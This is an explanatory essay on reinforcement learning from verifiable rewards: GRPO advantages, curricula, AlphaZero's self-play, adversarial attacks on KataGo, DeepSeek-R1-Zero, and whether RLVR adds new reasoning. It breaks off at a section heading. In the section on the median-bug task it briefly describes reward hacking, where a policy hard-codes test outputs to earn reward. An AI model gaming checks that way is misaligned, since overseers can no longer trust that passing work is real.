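# Can reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards scale beyond hand-built environments and graders?

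## How reinforcement learning from checkable rewards works

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining produces the base model, which developers then train further. Since 2024, a growing share of this later training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scores come from an automatic check. For example, a program compares the model's final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests.

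The method works best in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to run. It needs tasks and checks, and so far people have made most of them by hand. Models can now do some of this work. We don't yet know how far RLVR can go once models do most of it, and much of the answer depends on a few lines of arithmetic inside the training loop.

### A maths task and a software task

A training question might be how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The training program stores the question with its answer and wraps the question in a prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical set-up. The prompt instructs the model to write its reasoning first, between a pair of tags, and then its answer. In maths, the answer goes inside a box so that a simple rule can find it.

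The model in training now attempts the question several times. Researchers call this model the policy because they treat it mathematically as a probability distribution over responses, and they call each complete attempt a rollout. DeepSeek drew 16 rollouts per question, but this example uses eight. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. Suppose two end in 24, three omit the factor 5 and end in 12, and three multiply the exponents and end in 6. The grader, which is whatever turns a rollout into a reward, extracts the boxed number and returns 1 if it is 24 and 0 otherwise. A grader that checks correctness by comparing answers, running code or checking a proof is called a verifier. This one ignores the reasoning, so a rollout that reached 24 through two mistakes that cancel out would earn the full reward.

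The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the text of the two successful rollouts becomes a little more probable and the text of the six failures a little less. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them at random into 16 mini-batches of 512, and made one update from each before generating new rollouts with the updated policy.

Suppose the software task is to fix a function in a code repository that returns the wrong median when a list has an even number of entries. The prompt describes the bug. The policy opens a file, edits a line, and runs the program, receiving the computer's output after each command before it issues the next. The environment consists of the repository and computer, the actions the policy can take, and the rules that determine their results. The rollout is the full sequence of commands and outputs. When the policy stops, the grader runs tests that the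 policy has not seen. The list [1, 3] must give 2, [1, 2, 3, 10] must give 2.5, and the old tests on odd-length lists must still pass. If every test passes, the reward is 1. The update is the same as before, except that it applies only to the tokens the policy wrote, not to the computer's output.

If the policy had seen the tests, it could have written a function that returns 2 for [1, 3], 2.5 for the other list, and nonsense for everything else. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the task's author wanted. In a milder version, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) found in bug-fixing experiments that models trained with RLVR tend to rewrite whole functions where a human programmer would make a minimal edit. Passing the tests doesn't require a small change, so the reward doesn't favour one.

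### The objective and the group-relative advantage

*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper from the Allen Institute for AI that gave RLVR its name, has the policy maximise, on average over prompts and responses,

v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is a response drawn from the policy π_θ, whose weights are θ. The term v(x, y) is the verifier's reward, which *Tulu 3* set to 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, though 1 and 0 are more common. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model π_ref, often the model from which reinforcement learning started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has drifted, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason to limit drift is that in most of the *Tulu 3* runs, models that drifted further scored lower on average across a broad set of benchmarks. The penalty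 is optional, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, as several large training efforts had done before.

The reward can also be a score on a scale, rather than all or nothing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that many scientific and engineering goals are matters of degree. For example, a program for a graphics chip can run somewhat faster, or a numerical method can have somewhat less error.

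The objective leaves open how to get from rewards to changes in the weights. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the reward to expect, and judges each rollout against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and judges each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. Rollout i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

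A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the divisor example, two of eight rollouts succeeded, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from some attempts to others. For each rollout, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. It then adds up the results.

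Developers often take several update steps from one batch of rollouts, so the policy comes to differ from the one that generated them. As a safeguard, GRPO tracks the ratio of a rollout's current probability to its probability when it was generated, and stops pushing that probability further once the ratio passes a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the batch stops raising a successful rollout's probability once the rollout has become 20% more likely.

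Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a rare success a large advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, a success's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of failures to successes in the group, so a lone success in eight attempts gets √7, or about 2.65. This is desirable when the success reflects a sound new approach, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the policy can also reach the right answer by chance, in which case the lucky guess gets the largest weight in the group. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution.

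### Tasks that teach nothing

Now suppose all eight rollouts reach 24. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight fail. In both cases, the group takes as much computing as any other, but its rewards don't change the weights.

A group of rollouts carries no signal when all of them succeed or all of them fail. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size and p is the policy's chance of solving the task. For groups of eight, the probability is under 1% when p is 0.5, 10% when p is 0.25, 43% when p is 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.01. Larger groups help with hard tasks, but at p = 0.001 it takes about 700 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing at least one success, and at p = 0 larger groups don't help.

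*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect by training a small model on only 190 problems from a standard competition maths set. The model had previously solved each problem on either all of 512 attempts or none. During training, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a natural curriculum because learning concentrates on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability. That is true, but this curriculum can only choose among the tasks it has. As the policy improves, it starts to solve some tasks every time, and they stop contributing to learning. Some tasks that were out of reach come within reach, while the rest are still never solved. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, note that training can stall completely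 when the remaining problems are all too easy or too hard. To keep improving the policy, RLVR therefore needs new tasks that match its current ability.

Very hard but solvable tasks are difficult to identify, because a task that nobody solves may be broken. *K2-Horizon* ran agents four times on each candidate task and examined those with no successes. When a task was broken, the leading cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the verifier, so that the verifier passed the flawed reference and rejected every correct answer. A search for very hard tasks will collect many tasks with this flaw.

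### The contrast with human feedback

RLVR's objective comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make models helpful and well-mannered. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the model on responses that people wrote. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. In the standard formula, a 2-point gap predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning raises the policy's score under the reward model, with a KL penalty like the one above. RLVR keeps this last stage but replaces the reward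 model with a verifier.

Checkable rewards tend to fail in different ways from reward models. A reward model estimates people's taste and is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. Optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual responses, including some that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It did use them for general conversation in the final stage of training R1, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. *Tulu 3* reports better results from the verifier alone than from adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's.

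A verifier's reward is less noisy but often absent. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to estimating rare events, where most of the effort goes into finding any success. The reward is also narrow, because a program mostly can't check tone, helpfulness or safety. Liu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, and in practice the finished R1 used both. To train on work without an answer key, developers have to rely on an estimate of quality, now often from a language model acting as grader, called a language-model judge.

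The method developed over about a year. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but still used a learned reward model as the grader. In September OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that owed its gains on reasoning benchmarks to large-scale reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November. It used PPO and reported modest gains. Its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 64.4 to 64.8 on average across all benchmarks. In January 2025 DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based grading, and one of its models, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between o1 and its successor o3.

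### What someone has to supply

The loop needs four inputs: a base model, a stream of tasks, environments and graders.

The base model matters because, by the arithmetic above, a policy that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from it. Pretraining (or some later training on examples) has to bring the success rate above zero first.

A task is one objective within an environment, together with its grader. *Tulu 3* used 29,946 prompts for reinforcement learning, drawn mostly from material people had already written. Half came from two public collections of maths problems with answers, and the other half combined ordinary instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. Prompts like these need almost no environment, since the policy writes some text and stops. The median bug needs a working computer with the right files and software, and an office assistant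 might need a mock company with email and a calendar. Graders range from a one-line comparison to a test suite that takes longer to write than the solution.

Papers divide these inputs differently. Zeng and colleagues use "environment" to mean a prompt template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier, taken together. In their simplest example, the program generates a random array of numbers, the policy has to sort it, and the verifier compares the result with the output of a sorting program. Longer arrays make harder problems. One such environment can generate as many tasks as needed, but they are all of the same kind.

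A language model could write the environments and graders, but it might set problems it can't solve and then grade the answers incorrectly.

### The gap between solving and checking

The worry is manageable where checking a solution is easier than finding one. This difference in difficulty is called the solve–verify gap, and the subset-sum problem illustrates it. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing numbers from 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 that add up to 21. Five numbers have only 32 subsets, so a solution such as 8 + 13 is easy to find, but fifty numbers have about 10¹⁵. Some methods are faster than trying every subset, but in the worst case the work for every known method still grows exponentially with the length of the input. Checking a proposed answer to the fifty-number problem takes at most 49 additions and a comparison, plus confirming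 that the numbers come from the list.

Setting the problem is also easy. The setter picks a subset first and uses its total as the target, which guarantees a solution without any search. The checker doesn't need the setter's subset, because it can test the sum directly and accept other solutions. In the small instance, 3 + 8 + 10 also makes 21, so a grader that compared answers with a stored 8 + 13 would reject a correct response. Other problems have the same structure. One can make a Sudoku by blanking cells in a completed grid, or an integration problem by differentiating a known function.

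Shi and colleagues describe a second form of the gap, which doesn't depend on the problem's intrinsic difficulty. A model may be able to write a correct sorting program and still make mistakes when it has to sort eighty numbers without running code. If the grader can run code and the model can't, the program's output serves as the answer key. Zeng and colleagues compare this to teaching a pupil long multiplication when calculators exist; the practice might be valuable even though the sorted list isn't.

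Shi and colleagues say the policy cannot close the gap by gaming the verifier, because the verifier is frozen code. This seems too strong to me as a general claim about frozen code, because freezing code also preserves any mistakes in it.

A checker that accepts malformed answers will keep accepting them however long training lasts. One method screens each new environment for faults like this before training on it.

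For many tasks, checking an answer is little or no easier than producing one. Judging whether a business plan is sound may take as much insight as writing one, and the results that would settle the question are years away.

### Two measures of progress

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its many tasks.

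Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can find a solution at all. If a base model solves a task in 1% of tries, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. If RLVR then raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises fiftyfold, while pass@256 can rise by only eight points. But at large k, a model can also score well by guessing. When the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it.

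The other measure describes a whole training run. Khatri and colleagues plot the score on held-out problems against the compute C spent on reinforcement learning, and fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score at the start. A is the fitted ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The paper measures compute in GPU-hours, but a count of rollouts works equally well for illustration. Let R0 = 0.40, A = 0.67, B = 1 and Cmid = 1 million rollouts. At 1 million rollouts the score is 0.40 + 0.27/2 = 0.535. At 10 million it is 0.40 + 0.27/1.1, or about 0.645, and at 100 million it is about 0.667. The first tenfold increase in rollouts adds 11 points and the next adds 2.

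The ceiling applies only to a particular run, since the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Every sigmoid levels off, so a good fit doesn't by itself prove that the run would have stopped improving. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data. For example, a curve with A = 0.94 and Cmid = 2 million would score 0.426 at 100,000 rollouts, while the curve above scores 0.425, a difference too small for any experiment to detect. At 10 million rollouts, the scores would be 0.85 and 0.645.

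## AlphaZero: self-play inside a game with fixed rules

AlphaZero is a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It dates from 2017, several years before RLVR, and remains the best-known case of a system that made almost all of its own training data. How much of its success could carry over to language models depends on what the games provided.

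AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016, looked more like RLVR. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how AlphaGo's policy first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. It then played earlier versions of itself, and a simple algorithm made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The policy trained by imitation won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, and after more than a million games of self-play the policy won 85%. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human moves, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

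### How search improves on the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network's policy output gives each move a probability, and its value output estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are noise at first.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, looks ahead from the current position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran 800 simulations for every move in training. Each simulation follows one line of play through the tree of possible continuations. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest total of

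Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that took it. The U term steers simulations towards moves with high P, but it shrinks as N grows, so the search also tries other moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. If the game has ended there, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead of the network's evaluation.

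Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The first simulations mostly follow A. A few moves deeper, they reach a reply that captures a rook, and A's average value falls from +0.2 to −0.3. B's average stays at +0.1, so later simulations mostly follow B. By the end, 600 of the 800 simulations have followed B, 120 have followed A and 80 have followed other moves. AlphaZero converts these counts into new probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, and draws its move from them.

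The search used the same network that had initially ranked A higher. It did better because the loss of a rook is easier to evaluate after it has happened, and because errors tend to cancel when the search averages many evaluations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the benefit of search for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 when it played the network's top-ranked move without searching and 5,185 when it searched, a gap at which the network alone would win about one game in 200,000.

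### How the network learns from the search

After each game, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's own. If v was +0.1 and the player won (z = +1), the first term is 0.81, and the update raises the prediction for positions like that one. The second term is smallest when p matches π, so it pushes the network's probability for move B from 10% towards 75%. The last term keeps the weights small.

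The next search then starts from a better guess, gets further with its 800 simulations and produces a better target. Researchers call this policy improvement. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that it requires the value estimates to be accurate enough. A random network's estimates are useless, but near the end of a game the search reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network can learn to judge late positions from these scores, then the positions that lead to them, and so on back towards the opening.

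Silver and colleagues also compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that they trained to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

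AlphaZero's training was larger. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), which gives the full results, describes 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games while 16 newer ones trained the network. Each run made 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion positions in all. Training took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours for shogi, and 13 days for Go. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Repeated training runs reached similar strength.

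### What the games provided

People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, a network design suited to a grid, the search algorithm and a few settings, such as a maximum game length. It had no pretraining, and it generated all of its training positions, the targets for its moves and its opponents.

It could do so partly because a computer can simulate a board game exactly and with very little compute. In chess training, 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds. A successor called MuZero learned to plan without knowing the rules, but it still needed a real game to play millions of times. Self-play has also worked in Stratego, where the opponent's pieces are hidden. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), a program called Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself and then beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to 1, with four draws.

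The result of a game is also unambiguous. A few lines of code can detect checkmate, and no style of play can make the code record a loss as a win.

Finally, the opponent improves whenever the learner does. Equal players each win about half of their decisive games, and results are most informative at that win rate. AlphaZero stays near it throughout training without anyone having to choose harder tasks. The opponent also can't make the task impossible or meaningless, because both sides start from the same position and follow the same rules.

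### Which differences from RLVR are essential

Ordinary RLVR trains on a fixed set of tasks, but this is mostly an engineering choice, because a program can generate new problems and make them harder as the policy improves. In an online exchange about automating RLVR, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, estimated that three months on a gigawatt of computing would cost $3 billion and allow about 300 trillion tokens of attempts. At 16 attempts per task and 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is enough for about a billion tasks. People can't write that many by hand, whereas AlphaZero could generate its 44 million training games of chess from one set of rules.

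The lack of an opponent is also partly a choice. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) adds one to training on problems with known answers. The model first solves a problem correctly. The same model, given a different prompt, then corrupts part of the reasoning, and the solver has to recover and still reach the right answer. Training rewards both roles, so the corruptions get harder to spot as the solver gets better at spotting them. However, the underlying problems stay the same, and the model could already solve them. In proposer–solver training, the opponent sets entirely new problems. Unlike a Go player, whose moves are limited by the rules, it can set problems that are ill-posed or whose answers nobody can check, so training needs a way to rule these out.

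Tree search is harder to classify. Language models can use it in principle, and AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's recipe to formal mathematics, where a program checks each step. In ordinary text the tree is much larger. Dean puts a game of Go at about 150 moves with 250 choices each, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Pretraining narrows the plausible choices to a handful, so the more serious obstacle is estimating the value of a partial answer. Someone who can tell that a chess player is a rook down may be unable to judge whether a half-finished proof will succeed. In software tasks, a single step can also mean running a test suite for a minute, and doing that 800 times for every decision would be impractical.

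Search gives AlphaZero a target for each move, even in games it loses, while a typical RLVR rollout earns one number that the algorithm spreads over every token. Chess came up in Nesov's exchange because of this difference. Nesov had argued that language models acquire deep skills only through RLVR, and that learning from material in the prompt, without changing the weights, could never reach the level of the best human chess players. Another participant replied that chess takes a lot of computing to learn compared with other RLVR tasks, especially without self-play and tree search, which greatly reduce the number of games needed. Nesov answered that the claim had been about learning from the prompt. Neither cited an experiment, but on the other participant's account, RLVR could teach a model chess but would need much more computing than AlphaZero did.

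For now, RLVR seems to need a model already trained on human text. AlphaZero can start from random play because a random Go player facing its own copy wins half the time, which gives it wins and losses to learn from immediately. But a random network writing text almost never succeeds. If the shortest acceptable answer were five tokens long, random choices from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce it about once in 10²⁵ attempts, so RLVR would have practically no successes to learn from.

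In exchange, RLVR works on a much wider range of tasks. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the chess network can't play Go. One language model can train on algebra, bug fixes and spreadsheets together, and what it learns from one may help with another. This breadth comes from training on human text, which AlphaZero didn't use.

### Whether self-play has a limit

Self-play within one game can't improve a player forever, even though the opponent always keeps up. Chess has a best possible result against perfect play, which most experts believe is a draw, and a player that always achieves it has nothing left to learn about winning. As both sides approach that point, nearly every game ends in a draw, and the results become as uninformative as a group of rollouts with identical rewards. Self-play keeps chess at the right difficulty, but it doesn't create other tasks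 to learn.

Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill well before its play is perfect. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program, trained in AlphaZero's style and far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, one adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

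The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The same attack works on several other strong Go programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out unaided.

There was good reason to expect otherwise, because self-play can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual training only approximates them. *GARIP* (2026) tested this in small games by freezing the trained policy and training a fresh opponent to beat it. In one game, the fresh opponent's win rate fell from 0.52 to 0.28 as self-play went on. In Connect Four, where plain self-play cycled,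 the opponent's win rate stayed at 0.79.

Attempts to fix the weakness have only partly worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, alternating attack and defence over nine rounds, and replacing the type of neural network. The first two worked well against attacks already used in training, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, usually with another version of the ring. The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to exploit. One new adversary won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play itself, because training only against an equal opponent that judges positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore positions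 that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against more varied opponents.

KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that few in the Go world had expected a human to win even with that handicap. A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotically, as if they didn't understand the game, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not a match record, but it is consistent with the experiments.

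The same thing could happen to a language model that sets its own tasks. It would get no practice on kinds of problems it never sets, and its success rate on its own tasks wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Why there is no ChatGPT-Zero

A more basic objection, raised in a forum debate about language models that train on their own output, is that there can be no "ChatGPT-Zero". According to this argument, a model that writes several answers and trains on the ones it judges best learns nothing new about the world, and only gets quicker at producing what it already considered best. After two or three rounds, it would judge all its answers equally good and stop improving. A Go program avoids this because the rules decide who won, whatever the program's own evaluation was, and because search keeps taking it to positions it hasn't seen.

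One reply was that a limited gain can still be large. A model could take sound reasoning, insert an error, and practise finding and fixing it, with the original as a reference. This should work as long as the gap between solving and verifying lasts. The participants mostly agreed that no such process could start from a random network, though one thought it might with vastly more computing, since evolution had done something similar.

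The objection is strongest against models that grade themselves. RLVR with a sound verifier has an external check, as Go does, and that check can keep correcting the policy for thousands of updates. But the verifier only scores attempts at the tasks it is given. Playing Go also creates new positions to learn from, whereas working through a fixed list of maths problems doesn't create new problems.

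## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: what the pretrained model supplies

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, started from random weights. Researchers disagree about how much of the final skill was already present in base models like this one. If RLVR only makes existing skills more reliable, it will stop helping once they are reliable, however many tasks and graders a model can make for itself.

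### Training without worked solutions

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags, regardless of its content. DeepSeek left out worked solutions because it suspected that imitating people would narrow the range of methods the model tried, and because written solutions often omit the checking and backtracking behind them.

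Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The compute would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The average human contestant scored 37.8%. The contest took place before the base model's data cutoff of July 2024, so the pretraining text could have included some of the problems. DeepSeek deleted texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, including about six million maths texts, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases.

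The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as behaviour the model developed without being taught, which is fair in that the reward didn't target these changes. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

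The finished model, R1, went through more stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples and ran a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, and did worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The extra stages mostly improved readability and helpfulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' responses to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

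### What people and pretraining supplied

People supplied most of the tasks. The paper's supplement lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Programs generated some of the logic problems, and the other tasks came with answers or tests that people had written. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it couldn't check them reliably.

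Models did help with some of the later work on R1. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 contest problems whose official tests aren't public. DeepSeek then used human submissions to filter the tests, throwing out those that known correct submissions failed and keeping those that caught known wrong ones.

Pretraining gave DeepSeek-V3-Base the ability to attempt the questions. The training text came from web pages and e-books and included a lot of maths and code, so it contained many examples of people reasoning step by step. It also contained some answers written by OpenAI's models, because such answers were already common on the web. According to the supplement, training on this text lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones.

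DeepSeek's early failures showed how much the pretrained model matters. It tried the same training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both started repeating themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially.

Reinforcement learning also seems to work on a small base model if its pretraining has covered the subject well. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. That is far below R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME 2024, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored only 7.9% and 4.6%. The result is cleaner evidence than R1-Zero's score because Alibaba released the base model before OpenAI released o1 and before the 2025 contest took place. The base model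 therefore can't have picked up long reasoning from the first such models or seen the 2025 problems.

Reinforcement learning can also leave a small model well short of what a model its size can do. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after being fine-tuned on R1's outputs, which is called distillation.

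### Answers the model never samples

RLVR trains on-policy, so the policy learns only from its own attempts and can't reinforce an answer it never samples. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in 64,000 rollouts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^64,000, or about 6%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 693,000 rollouts. R1-Zero's training made 1.6 passes through its questions, with 16 rollouts per question in each pass, or about 26 rollouts per question in total. With 26 rollouts, the chance of solving a one-in-a-million problem at least once is about 1 in 40,000.

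The relevant probability is the total across all correct responses, since any particular wording of a long solution is extremely unlikely. This total changes during training because all tasks share the same weights. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones from one in a million to one in a hundred, at which point the harder ones start to contribute to learning. Sampling therefore limits where learning can start, but how far it can then spread is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

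### The case that RLVR only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS.

The study compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion, with versions trained by GRPO on school and competition maths. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Each model attempted most benchmark problems 128 times and AIME problems 1,024 times. The trained models scored much higher on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter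 base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, chosen because they were strong at AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind as k rose. Results were similar for programming and visual maths.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its scores on 821 held-out ones:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
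|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave much the same picture as GRPO at the first checkpoint.

Results on individual problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

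Training can make some problems harder for the model because the objective rewards the average success rate. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and, as a side effect, lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. The model rarely solves the second problem in a group of eight attempts, so training does little to keep its success rate on that problem from falling.

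By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's outputs beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR can't.

### How much pass@k can show

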